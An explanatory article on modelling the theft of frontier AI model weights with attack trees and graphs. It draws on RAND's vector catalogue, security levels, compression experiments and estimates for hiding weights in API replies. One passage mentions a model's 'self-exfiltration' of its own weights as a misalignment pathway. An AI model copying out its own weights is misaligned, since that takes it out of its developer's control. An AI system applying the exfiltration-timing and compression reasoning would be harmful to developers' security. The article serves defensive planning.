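# Attack trees and attack graphs for theft of frontier model weights

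## What attack trees, attack graphs and model weights are

An attack tree is a diagram that starts from an attacker's goal and breaks it down into the steps that would achieve it. An attack graph shows the positions an attacker could hold inside a computer system and the moves that lead from one to another. Security analysts have used such diagrams since the 1990s to work out how an attacker could break in and which defences would stop them. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, can use them to plan against the theft of a model's weights.

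### Weights, and why anyone would steal them

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts these numbers, usually billions of them, until the model does its job well. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

Model weights tempt thieves because they cost far more to make than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the non-profit research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief doesn't have to pay for training, collect the data or do the research, but still needs computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout that the weights fit into. RAND put the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Many more employees know the architecture than have access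 to the weights, and a thief might infer it from the weights anyway. These prices are from 2024, and other models have since overtaken the ones cited.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up about protecting research know-how, says that a stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen training method is valuable only to a group with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk on data centres and weights, points out that the thief can also strip out the safety training that the developer added before release. The developer loses all say over who uses the model, and no one can recall a copy once it is out. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its day, citing Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024.

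The size of the weights file helps the defender. Unlike a training technique, which a researcher can memorize, terabytes of data have to leave over a network or on a device, and a company can watch for that much egress (data leaving a protected network).

### Where the copies are

A model's weights exist in many copies, which makes them much harder to protect than a single copy would be. During training, the weights sit in the memory of the training chips, and the training software regularly saves a snapshot so that a crash does not destroy the run. When training ends, the developer keeps an encrypted master copy in a storage system called the weight store. Staff who evaluate or fine-tune the model load further copies onto research machines. The servers that answer customers' requests also hold copies, and they normally need the weights decrypted in memory, so encrypting the stored file does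 not protect them there.

RAND uses a slightly different list of five environments: training, research, internal use, public access through a programming interface, and "on-premises" deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines. In May 2025 Thiergart said that some weights were also still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to cut back on this. These copies matter because a thief can target whichever copy is worst protected. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" as a separate method of attack, and treats gathering the copies onto a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls.

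### Attack trees

The best-known account of attack trees, Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999), begins with the example of a safe. The root node is the goal, opening the safe. Below it are four ways to do it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for a faulty installation beforehand. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an OR node. Learning the combination by eavesdropping is an AND node, which requires all of its children, because the attacker has to listen in and also get the owner to say the combination aloud. A step that the analyst does not break down further is a leaf.

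An invented example with four leaves, this time about weights, is enough for the remaining definitions:

```
GOAL: hold a usable copy of the weights                  (OR)
   A. An employee with access hands over a copy
   Steal the encrypted copy and unlock it                (AND)
      B. Copy the encrypted file from the weight store
      Get the decryption key                             (OR)
         C. Through a flaw in the key-management software
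         D. Through a stolen administrator account
```

In logical notation, the attacker succeeds if A ∨ (B ∧ (C ∨ D)) is true, where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". A minimal attack is a set of leaves that achieves the goal and stops doing so if any leaf is removed. The minimal attacks here are {A}, {B, C} and {B, D}. The set {A, B} also achieves the goal, but it is not minimal because A is enough on its own.

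A minimal cut is the defender's counterpart, a set of leaves that stops every attack in the tree when all of them are blocked, but not if any one is left unblocked. This tree has two, {A, B} and {A, C, D}, which can be found by swapping "and" and "or" throughout the formula. The second is minimal despite being larger, because unblocking any of its three leaves lets an attack through. Both cuts contain A, so guarding the keys cannot stop the theft as long as an employee can hand over a copy.

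Terminology varies between authors, and the term "minimum cut set" can seriously mislead readers. *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) describes it as a path to the goal that fails if any single vulnerability on it is removed. Such a path is a minimal attack, which is the opposite of a minimal cut.

Schneier used the safe to show how an analyst evaluates a tree. He marked each leaf as possible or impossible, then worked upwards. An OR node is possible if any of its children is possible, and an AND node is possible only if all of them are. With his made-up markings, cutting the safe open and bribing its owner were the only possible attacks. Analysts also give leaves other values, called attributes, such as cost or chance of success.

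Analysts must judge how far to break down a goal. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), a survey of more than 30 such methods, describes analysts refining a goal until they reach actions that are easy to understand and quantify. A single leaf, such as C above, could still represent months of work by a skilled team. A tree can also omit attacks. Schneier advised listing every attack one can think of, passing the tree to somebody else for additions, and repeating the process, possibly for months, but he admitted that one may still forget an attack. A minimal cut therefore blocks every attack in the tree but may not block attacks the analysts missed.

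### Attack graphs

Suppose, again as an invention, that an attacker has an ordinary user's access to an engineer's laptop. The other two machines are an evaluation server and the weight store. A survey of the three machines turns up five possible moves:

1. From ordinary user on the laptop to ordinary user on the evaluation server, through a saved login.
2. From ordinary user to administrator on the evaluation server, through an unpatched flaw.
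3. From administrator on the evaluation server to reading the weight store, with a credential kept on that server.
4. From administrator on the evaluation server to administrator on the laptop, because both use the same password.
5. From administrator on the laptop to reading the weight store, with a backup credential kept on the laptop.

The attack graph has a node for each position and an arrow for each move. Two routes lead to the weight store: moves 1, 2, 3 and moves 1, 2, 4, 5. An administrator who looked only at the evaluation server might delete the credential there without noticing that the longer route was still open. Patching the flaw in move 2 closes both routes.

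On the longer route, the attacker returns to the laptop with more access to it. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), Phillips and Swiler argued that fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace how equipment fails, were a poor fit for networks because they cannot represent this kind of cycle. In their graphs, a node usually combines the machine, the attacker's level of access and the effects of the attack so far, so the laptop in the example appears twice, once for each level of access.

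Authors differ in what their nodes represent. *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023) compares 70 named types of model. In some, a node stands for the state of the entire network, while in others it stands for a single condition or a machine. Readers need to know which convention a graph follows to interpret it correctly.

*Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (Sheyner and Wing, 2004) gives a strict definition. Its model *M* consists of a set of states *S*, a relation τ that lists the permitted transitions between them, and an initial state *s*₀. *L*(*M*) is the set of all runs that the model allows, and *P* is the set of runs in which the attacker does not achieve the goal. The attack graph is *L*(*M*) \ *P*, the set of runs in which the attacker does achieve it. In the three-machine example, these runs are the two routes.

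### How a tree differs from a graph

People usually draw a tree, working down from the goal, while software usually computes a graph from data about machines, connections and accounts. But Sheyner and Wing reproduce a graph that a "red team" (specialists who attack a system to test it) at Sandia National Laboratories drew by hand, filling a whiteboard from floor to ceiling.

The two methods tend to miss different things. A network scan won't show that an employee would take a bribe, so leaf A of the toy tree would probably never appear in a computed graph. People drawing a tree will think of the bribe but may well overlook the shared password in move 4, because nobody remembers setting it. A path in a graph also gives the order of the steps, whereas a plain AND node records only that all of them must happen, so the toy tree doesn't show whether the thief goes for the file or the key first.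 An analyst can also use the two together, for example by computing a graph of how an attacker might reach leaf D.

### Where the methods came from

Trees came to security from reliability engineering. Kordy and colleagues trace the first graphical technique for modelling attacks to Weiss's "threat logic trees" of 1991, which closely resembled fault trees. They credit the name "attack trees" to *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998), and note that other writers often credit Schneier alone. Schneier co-wrote that paper, and the name is probably a little older, since the abstract of a patent he filed in December 1996 uses it. His 1999 article brought the idea to more readers.

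Attack graphs appeared at about the same time. In 1998, Phillips and Swiler of Sandia proposed generating them automatically by matching a library of known attack steps against a description of the network and a profile of the attacker. They acknowledged the similar "privilege graph", which Dacier and colleagues had developed independently. Red teams still drew attack graphs by hand, which *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*, a 2002 paper by Sheyner, Wing and colleagues, called impractical beyond a hundred nodes. The paper instead used model checking, in which software explores the states of a model and reports the runs that break a stated rule, here that the intruder never reaches the goal. This worked on tiny networks, but according to Lippmann and Ingols, adding a fifth machine and a few more vulnerabilities raised the running time from five seconds to hours.

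### RAND's catalogue and its two scales

None of this early work dealt with AI. The usual starting point for weights is RAND's 2024 report, which is based on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, in nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that already has a patch |
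| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Social engineering |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Deliberate backdoors in products |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Less secure extra copies |
| AI-specific | 5 | Prompts that trigger code execution |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Vendors with access to information |
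| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes |

Attackers have used most of these vectors somewhere. RAND included a vector if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

The report also sets up two matching scales. Operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, grades an attacker's operation by its people, time, money and access. Security level, SL1 to SL5, grades the protection around the weights by which of those operations it should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint both sets of definitions, which come down to this:

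| Class | Attacker | Rough size of the operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely stop them |
| OC2 | Opportunistic professionals | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 can likely stop most |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and far more access | SL3 can likely stop them |
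| OC4 | Leading state institutions, standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 can likely stop most |
| OC5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most |

The wording in the last column weakens towards the bottom, where the experts also disagreed more. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

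There is little evidence on which security levels companies have reached. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Thiergart's estimate is informal and Faisal's account of the anonymous sources is second-hand, but the two are broadly consistent.

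RAND's list is not an attack tree because it doesn't show how the vectors combine. RAND acknowledges that attackers combine vectors but leaves that analysis outside the chapter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise describe the entries in their own longer list as "individual techniques, not complete operations". RAND's list includes bribery, flaws in access-control software and stolen credentials, which cover leaves A, C and D of the toy tree. But it doesn't show that A is enough by itself while C and D are useless without B. Thirty-eight vectors allow about 275 billion combinations (2³⁸). Somebody who knows the system has to work out which of them reach the weights, and RAND's list is a good checklist of candidate leaves for that work.

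## Deciding what counts as theft and which attackers to include

The root of the toy tree was "hold a usable copy of the weights". That wording leaves open what makes a copy usable, which of the many copies count, how long the attacker has and who the attacker is. An analyst should decide all of this before drawing the tree, because each decision adds or removes leaves and so changes which defences appear to be enough.

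### What the thief must end up with

The narrowest root goal is to steal a complete, exact copy of the weights. A broader one includes any copy that works nearly as well, even if it is compressed. An analyst could also count the theft as complete only when the thief has the code to run the model too.

Adding the code to the definition of theft can distort the results. If the toy tree gains a leaf E, "steal the code that runs the model", the attacker succeeds when (A ∨ (B ∧ (C ∨ D))) ∧ E is true, and {E} by itself becomes a minimal cut. According to this tree, the developer could prevent theft by protecting only the code, even though a capable thief who knows or infers the architecture could write new code. Once the tree includes that alternative as leaf F, the cut grows to {E, F}, and the developer can't block F because the thief does that work on their own premises. It is usually safer to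 leave the code out of the root and record the assumption that the thief can get the model running. That assumption probably overestimates amateurs (OC1).

### How long a copy takes to leave

Take an invented model with 1 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), at 2 bytes each. The file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Suppose the thief can send 100 megabits per second out of the network. The transfer time in seconds is

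*t* = 8*Pb* / (*kr*)

where *P* is the number of parameters, *b* the bytes per parameter, *k* the compression factor and *r* the rate in bits per second.

| Copy of the invented model | Size | Time at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full, 2 bytes per parameter | 2 terabytes | 44 hours |
| Compressed 4-fold | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours |
| Compressed 16-fold | 125 gigabytes | 2 hours 47 minutes |

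Someone who checks the egress figures every morning would have at least one chance to interrupt the full transfer, but could miss the one that is 16 times smaller until it was over.

Limits on egress have the same problem. In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" for the systems that hold its weights. If the developer of the invented model wants any theft to take at least 30 days, a cap of about 6.2 megabits per second is low enough for the full copy. The copy that is 16 times smaller would take less than two days to steal under that cap. Slowing that theft to 30 days would require a cap of about 0.39 megabits per second, which may be too low for a server that has to answer customers.

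Compression doesn't help the thief on every branch, though, because good encryption makes a file look like random data, which no software can shrink. A thief who copies the encrypted file before getting the key has to move all 2 terabytes, while one who gets the key first may be able to decrypt and compress the weights inside the network. The toy tree represents both sequences as the same minimal attack, so the analyst has to split leaf B in two to show the difference.

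### The evidence on compression

The 16-fold figure comes from an experiment in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Developers normally compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which limits how much they can compress it. A thief can compress it further by accepting a badly damaged copy and repairing it later. The researchers split each layer's weights into small groups, replaced each group with the nearest entry in a codebook, and then compressed the remaining error in the same way one to four times. After decompression, they trained the model a little more to restore it.

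Two small open models were tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. Their original weights took 16 bits per parameter.

| Model and its original score | Bits per parameter | Compression | Score after repair | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, 56.5 | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 98% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 97% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 86% |
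| Qwen2-7B, 70.5 | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 93% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 87% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 69% |

The paper's "16×" refers to the smaller model at 1.15 bits, which is strictly a 14-fold compression and would lengthen the hypothetical theft to about 3 hours 12 minutes. Repairing that model took 1 billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of its original training data. A model with random weights stayed at chance after the same repair, so the repaired model's knowledge must have come from the compressed weights. A model compressed to 1.15 bits with AQLM, a leading method of ordinary compression, also fell to chance.

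I would be wary of carrying these numbers over to a frontier model.

Qwen2-1.5B has less than a five-hundredth of the invented model's parameters. Its exam score also does not reflect all of the damage, since at 1.15 bits its error in predicting ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69. Qwen2-7B lost 22 points at only 11-fold compression, although it had just 50 million tokens of repair. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models compress better, perhaps 160-fold for Llama-3-70B. For that model, they measured how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals but did not fully test how well it worked. They also mention that developers already commonly serve models at two- or four-fold compression. A thief who starts from a 4-bit copy can shrink it only another four-fold by going down to 1 bit.

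Even so, the results are strong enough to rule out "a complete copy" as the root, since that wording would omit a theft that gives the thief nearly all of the model's capability. "Usable" needs a threshold. If a copy counts when it keeps 90% of the original's exam score, the smaller model's 14-fold copy qualifies but its 28-fold copy doesn't. A developer can run this test on its own model. Until it does, 16-fold is a reasonable cautious assumption.

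Accepting compressed copies also adds a leaf to the tree, because the thief has to compress the weights on the developer's machines. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the defender might notice the computation. The developer can try to block this step, but not the repair, which happens elsewhere.

### Why distillation needs its own root

Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers, which the copier collects through the public interface. The new model behaves similarly but has different weights. Brown and colleagues note that such models typically perform significantly worse than the original.

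If distillation sat under the same root as weight theft, it would be a minimal attack by itself, and every minimal cut would need a leaf such as "ask the model many questions", which the developer sells as a product. Success at distillation is also a matter of degree. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), as summarised by the security blog ai.rud.is (2026) in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, defines a successful distillation attack as one that collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement on tests of coding, cyber-offence or biology. Anthropic's defences against distillation summarise or paraphrase the model's visible reasoning so that a copier learns less from it, which would not protect a weight file.

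The public interface can still be part of a weight theft. In Brown and colleagues' scenario, intruders on a server hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary replies to accounts they control, so the weights leave through the same channel that a distiller uses. Brown and colleagues also cite Carlini and colleagues (2024), who recovered the exact weights of a model's final layer through its interface, though a single layer isn't a usable copy of the model.

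Unauthorised use also differs from weight theft, because a developer can cut off access to a model it hosts but not to a stolen copy. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that gave access to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. They got no weights, and Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out.

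A developer should still read the trees for theft, distillation and unauthorised use together, because the same attacker may choose among all three routes. Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as stricter customer checks and distillation defences make the other two routes harder.

### Which copies count, and for how long

Every copy that would satisfy the root needs its own branch. Suppose the toy tree gains a leaf G, "take a decrypted copy from a cloud partner's server". The minimal cuts grow from {A, B} and {A, C, D} to {A, B, G} and {A, C, D, G}. If the analyst leaves G out because the contract makes the partner responsible for security, the tree will show a complete defence even though the partner's copy can still be stolen. Anthropic lists new computing capacity, spread across providers of uneven security maturity, among the reasons that protecting weights is getting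 harder.

The analyst has to find out whether outside evaluators hold a copy of the weights. Evaluators need a branch if they run the model on their own machines, but not if they only send it questions, because then they have no copy. Staff machines and training snapshots need a similar check, since a snapshot saved near the end of a run may be almost as good as the finished model.

Product names are a poor guide to which copies of the weights matter. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's Fable 5 and its invitation-only Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters against misuse. A thief who took the weights from a Fable 5 server would therefore also have Mythos 5, without the filters.

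The period matters because some thefts are slow. Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days as

*T* = *Mc* / (*ENs*)

where *M* is the model's size in bits, *c* the fraction left after compression, *E* the bits sent to each user per day, *N* the number of accounts the attacker controls and *s* the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. They assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, up to 200,000 accounts and a share of up to 10%. At those upper limits, users who receive only text would take 6,000 days to carry out the full model, and 188 days after 32-fold compression. If each user also receives one image a day, the times fall to 118 days and under 4 days.

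A one-year period therefore excludes the text-only route from the tree for a full copy but keeps it for a compressed one. The estimate of 188 days for a compressed copy is optimistic for the attacker, because it assumes 32-fold compression, which is more than the experiments achieved without a clear loss of quality. The study also assumes a fixed 0.1% chance of detection per day, however much data the attacker moves. That figure is a guess, but it gives the attacker an 83% chance of going unnoticed for 188 days and about a 0.25% chance of going unnoticed for 6,000.

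A longer period also covers more copies of the weights, because the developer may train a new model or sign up another cloud partner during that time.

### Which attackers to include

RAND's operational capacity classes are a convenient way to set the limit, since each has a budget, a team size and a time span. The analyst then checks whether the strongest attacker in scope could carry out each leaf. Leaving out a class can make a weak defence look complete. Suppose that leaf A of the toy tree requires a sophisticated insider, and leaf C requires a chain of new vulnerabilities that only a state could assemble. If both are out of scope, the tree shrinks to B ∧ D, and blocking D (the stolen administrator account) stops every modelled attack. But once both are included, A alone and {B, C} still succeed even with D blocked.

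Anthropic's August report makes exclusions of this kind. According to ai.rud.is, its appendix on weight security covers criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers with chains of new vulnerabilities. The company added that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently meet the bar for stopping them, so the exclusion reflects a gap in defences and is not evidence that such attacks are unlikely. The appendix also lists ten controls, including egress limits and two-person approval for access to weights. The public version redacts caveats on six of them, and an outsider drawing an attack tree from it can't tell which six.

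The analyst also needs to define "insider". RAND puts insiders in OC3, alongside crime syndicates, so a company that excludes sophisticated insiders may be excluding part of what SL3 should stop. A technician at a cloud partner with physical access to the servers could count as an insider or an outsider, and if the analyst never says which, that person can be left out of the tree.

RAND's classes describe human operations, but the model itself could also try to copy its weights out. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), lists this "self-exfiltration" among the eight pathways that Anthropic's August report considers under misalignment. He is unconvinced that the company can reliably stop future models from doing it. An AI agent with access to the weights is much like an employee with access, so it needs a leaf next to A in the tree or an explicit exclusion.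 Mowshowitz also worries that picking out a few threats leads people to neglect the rest.

### What the December 2026 reports add

The Financial Times story of 4 December 2026, which placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, fits these exclusions. Faisal quotes Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has researched the two companies' security, as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the companies could do much more and that somebody should require them to. Anthropic disputed the account of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the story. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises it slightly differently, putting both companies below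 level 3.

Anthropic's objection casts doubt on the exact level, because assessors without internal access can miss controls and rate a company too low, or miss weaknesses and rate it too high. The objection matters less for whether the company could stop a capable state, since Anthropic concedes in its own report that it can't reliably do so. These accounts include no comparable statement from OpenAI, so the case against OpenAI depends more on the reviews and on Rosen. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out, the level describes the companies, not their models. It doesn't show which copy is easiest to steal.

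### Reporting the exclusions

An excluded leaf should stay on the diagram, marked as excluded, with the reason given. The analyst can then calculate the minimal cuts twice, once for the attackers in scope and once with every leaf restored, and publish both results. In the toy tree, the first calculation would show that blocking D is enough, and the second that blocking D leaves two attacks open. It also helps to date the analysis. Mowshowitz gives the August report's coverage date as 15 July 2026, almost five months before the Financial Times story.

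For the invented model, the root could read: "Within 12 months, an attacker of class OC3 or below, including insiders, holds, outside the developer's control, a copy of the weights that after repair keeps at least 90% of the original's exam score." The accompanying scope statement would include the copies on cloud partners' servers, evaluators' machines and staff laptops. It would exclude OC4 and OC5 operations because the developer can't yet stop them, and leave distillation and unauthorised use to separate trees.

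## Drawing the tree from the goal down

After fixing the root goal and the scope, the analyst draws the tree by repeatedly asking what an attacker would have to do to achieve each goal. *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees* (Mantel and Probst, 2019) describes this process as stepwise refinement. The analyst picks a goal with no children, adds children that show how an attacker could achieve it, and repeats this until every leaf is an action. In the paper's example of theft from a cash machine, "Have Pin" is a goal and "Install Camera" is an action. A leaf that describes something the attacker has, rather than does, usually needs further refinement.

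Little published advice exists on how to choose a node's children, so much of the procedure depends on judgement. In *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects*, Nishihara, Souma and colleagues (2022) report that most studies they know of neither explain how to break an attack down nor discuss in detail whether a given breakdown is valid.

### The running example

The tree below is for a fictional developer and is small enough to work through by hand. A role is a set of permissions that an account can take on.

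```
GOAL: hold a usable copy of the weights outside
      the developer's control                        (OR)
   Account route                                     (AND, in order)
      a1  Take over an employee's session
      a2  Reach a role that can read the weights
      x   Send the copy out over the network
   Server route                                      (AND, in order)
      b1  Run code on a serving machine
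      b2  Read the decrypted weights there
      x   Send the copy out over the network
   Insider route                                     (AND, in order)
      c1  Recruit an insider with read access
      Get the copy out                               (OR)
         x   Send the copy out over the network
         y   Carry the copy out on a storage device
```

The attacker succeeds if (a1 ∧ a2 ∧ x) ∨ (b1 ∧ b2 ∧ x) ∨ (c1 ∧ (x ∨ y)) is true. To find the minimal attacks, the analyst writes out one set of leaves for each combination of choices at the OR nodes, then drops any set that contains another. The account and server routes give one set each, and the insider route gives two:

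- {a1, a2, x}
- {b1, b2, x}
- {c1, x}
- {c1, y}

None of these contains another, so all four are minimal.

### Choosing the first split

The example splits first by route of access. An analyst could also split by where the copy sits or by type of attacker.

For a real system, location is probably the best choice. The analyst can check the branches against an inventory of copies to see whether any location is missing, and each location usually has a team responsible for it. RAND's five environments are a reasonable starting list. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this kind of analysis suits weights because they are files in well-defined places, unlike research know-how. The drawback is that the same steps can appear under several branches. A stolen session, for example, might lead to the training cluster, the research machines and the weight store.

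Splitting the tree by route reduces repetition and matches how many defenders divide their work, since the people who protect logins worry about stolen sessions wherever they lead. But a tree split this way wouldn't reveal a copy of the weights that everybody had forgotten.

If the scope is written in terms of OC classes, splitting the tree by attacker class works badly, because RAND defined each class to include the capacities of those below it. An OC3 branch would have to repeat everything in the OC2 and OC1 branches. It is easier to note on each leaf the weakest class that could carry out that step. Insiders still warrant their own branch, because they start with access that other attackers have to gain.

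RAND's nine categories of attack vector overlap, so they are not a ready-made first split for the tree. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that some categories group vectors by target, others by method and others by the access required. For instance, a prompt that makes a model execute code could go under "AI-specific" or "running unauthorised code".

How the analyst splits the goal shouldn't change the minimal attacks. Splitting the running example by how the copy leaves gives the formula (x ∧ ((a1 ∧ a2) ∨ (b1 ∧ b2) ∨ c1)) ∨ (c1 ∧ y), which has the same four sets. Analysts can use this to check a real tree. If two people split the same goal differently and get different minimal attacks, at least one of them has missed an attack or included one that doesn't work.

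### When to stop

A leaf is small enough when somebody can estimate how hard it is and one team owns the defence against it. "Hack the cluster" meets neither condition. In the running example, the network team would probably own x, and whoever vets staff would own c1. Finding a leaf that nobody owns is useful to the developer even before it does any calculation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list a vector separately only if it requires different security measures from the others and security professionals can clearly tell it apart. The same test works for deciding what should be a separate leaf. An attacker might achieve b1 through an unpatched flaw, which calls for faster patching, or through a malicious prompt, which calls for limits on what the model can execute. A real tree should make b1 an OR node with at least those two children, but b1 is a single leaf here to keep the example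 small.

### Ordered steps and repeated leaves

Mantel and Probst define an attack as a sequence of actions. An OR node collects the sequences of its children, a plain AND node allows its children's steps in any order, and an ordered AND (usually written SAND, for "sequential and") joins them in the order drawn. With plain AND nodes, the running example would allow 6 sequences on the account route, 6 on the server route and 4 on the insider route. Most of these 16 make no sense, because the thief sends out a copy before obtaining one. With ordered AND nodes, the example allows only 4 sequences, one for each minimal attack.

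The minimal attacks are sets, so the order of steps doesn't affect them. Order matters when the analyst adds up times or asks when a defender could interrupt, and it can also decide whether an attack works. *Is my attack tree correct?* (Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy, 2017) uses the example of a burglar who wants to reach a room without a camera detecting him. The paper's informal tree joins "camera deactivated" and "reach the room" with a plain AND. This AND is also satisfied by a burglar who walks past the working camera, comes back to switch it off and returns to the room, even though the camera has already detected him.

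The leaf x appears three times in the running example. Repeated leaves count as one if a single defence would stop the step wherever it appears. The invented developer sends all outgoing traffic through one gateway, so x is one leaf. If the serving machines had their own connection to the internet, the analyst would need two leaves, because closing one exit would leave the other open. The analyst can draw a shared leaf once, with a line from each parent, or repeat it under the same label. If it had three different labels, readers might think the developer has to block three separate steps.

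### Notation

Lallie, Debattista and Bal analysed more than 180 published trees and graphs for *A Review of Attack Graph and Attack Tree Visual Syntax* (2019) and found no standard notation, though fault trees have one. They counted more than 20 visual styles for trees and more than 70 for graphs. The vocabulary is just as inconsistent. Different authors call the same thing a "precondition", a "prerequisite" or a "predicate".

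In one of their examples, a published attack graph has arrows running from two conditions to one attack step but doesn't show whether the attacker needs both or either. The attacker needs both a login service that the attacking machine can reach and a user account on that machine. If the nodes in the running example had no labels, a reader who took them all for OR nodes would conclude that any one of the seven leaves was enough to steal the weights.

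Several research groups, including Mantel and Probst, mark AND with an arc across the lines and ordered AND with an arrow, and leave OR unmarked. This is fine for readers who know the convention, but writing the words beside each node takes little effort and stays clear after somebody redraws the tree for a slide.

### Children that do not add up to the parent

Under Mantel and Probst's definitions, the set of attacks depends only on a tree's leaves and on how the nodes combine them, so the intermediate goals are "mere decorations". An analyst can put the wrong children under a goal and still get a well-formed tree. *Attack Trees in Isabelle* (2018), which formalises attack trees in proof-checking software, similarly notes that refinement is purely syntactic, and that the possibility of an abstract attack doesn't guarantee that the refined attack is possible, or the reverse.

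The analyst has to check each node by asking whether an attacker could complete the children as marked without achieving the parent, and whether an attacker could achieve the parent in a way the children leave out. Audinot and colleagues turn these questions into formal tests. Let *P* be the set of paths through the system that achieve the parent's goal, and *C* the set that the children describe.

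| Test | Condition | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Meet | *C* and *P* share at least one path | The children never achieve the parent |
| Under-Match | *C* ⊆ *P* | Some described attacks do not work |
| Over-Match | *P* ⊆ *C* | Some working attacks are missing |
| Match | *C* = *P* | At least one of the two problems above |

For a defender, missing attacks are usually worse than attacks that don't work, which only waste effort.

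Nishihara and colleagues warn that many trees mix branches that describe the parent in more detail with branches that list events that must happen before it. Suppose an analyst draws "send the copy out" as a parent with b1 and b2 below it, because both happen first. The parent is no longer a leaf, so its own action drops out of the formula and the server route shrinks to {b1, b2}. Closing the network exit would then appear to do nothing against the server route. Nishihara and colleagues recommend writing down the effect of each child and checking whether the combined effects amount to the parent's effect. Here, b1 and b2 let the attacker read the weights on a server, but the parent requires a copy outside, so a step is missing.

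The opposite mistake is to require more steps than the attack needs. If the analyst writes AND(c1, x, y) for the insider route, the only insider attack in the tree is {c1, x, y}. Banning storage devices would then seem to stop the insider, who could in fact still use the network.

### Defences, hidden conditions and stubs

Some trees have defences among their leaves. If "egress monitoring" sits under the server route's AND node, then under the formula the theft succeeds only when monitoring is running, and the defender could "block" that leaf by switching the monitoring off. Analysts can spot this mistake by looking for leaves that name a control instead of an attacker's action. They can rewrite the leaf as "send the copy out without raising an alert", or save the control for an attack-defence tree, which has separate nodes for defences.

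Mantel and Probst would also leave bystanders' actions out of the attack tree. A hidden camera above a cash machine captures a PIN only if a customer types one in, and they would put the customer's action in a separate kind of diagram, an "exploit tree". Likewise, b2 works only after the developer has loaded the model onto the server. A note beside the leaf is enough to record this.

Missing preconditions are harder to spot. Audinot and colleagues observe that short node names tend to describe what the attacker wants and leave out where the attacker starts. They label each node with a starting and a finishing condition instead. For the account route, the labels might be:

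| Leaf | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | No access | Can act as the employee |
| a2 | Can act as the employee | Can read the weights from an internal machine |
| x | Can read the weights from a machine with an outside connection | Holds a copy outside |

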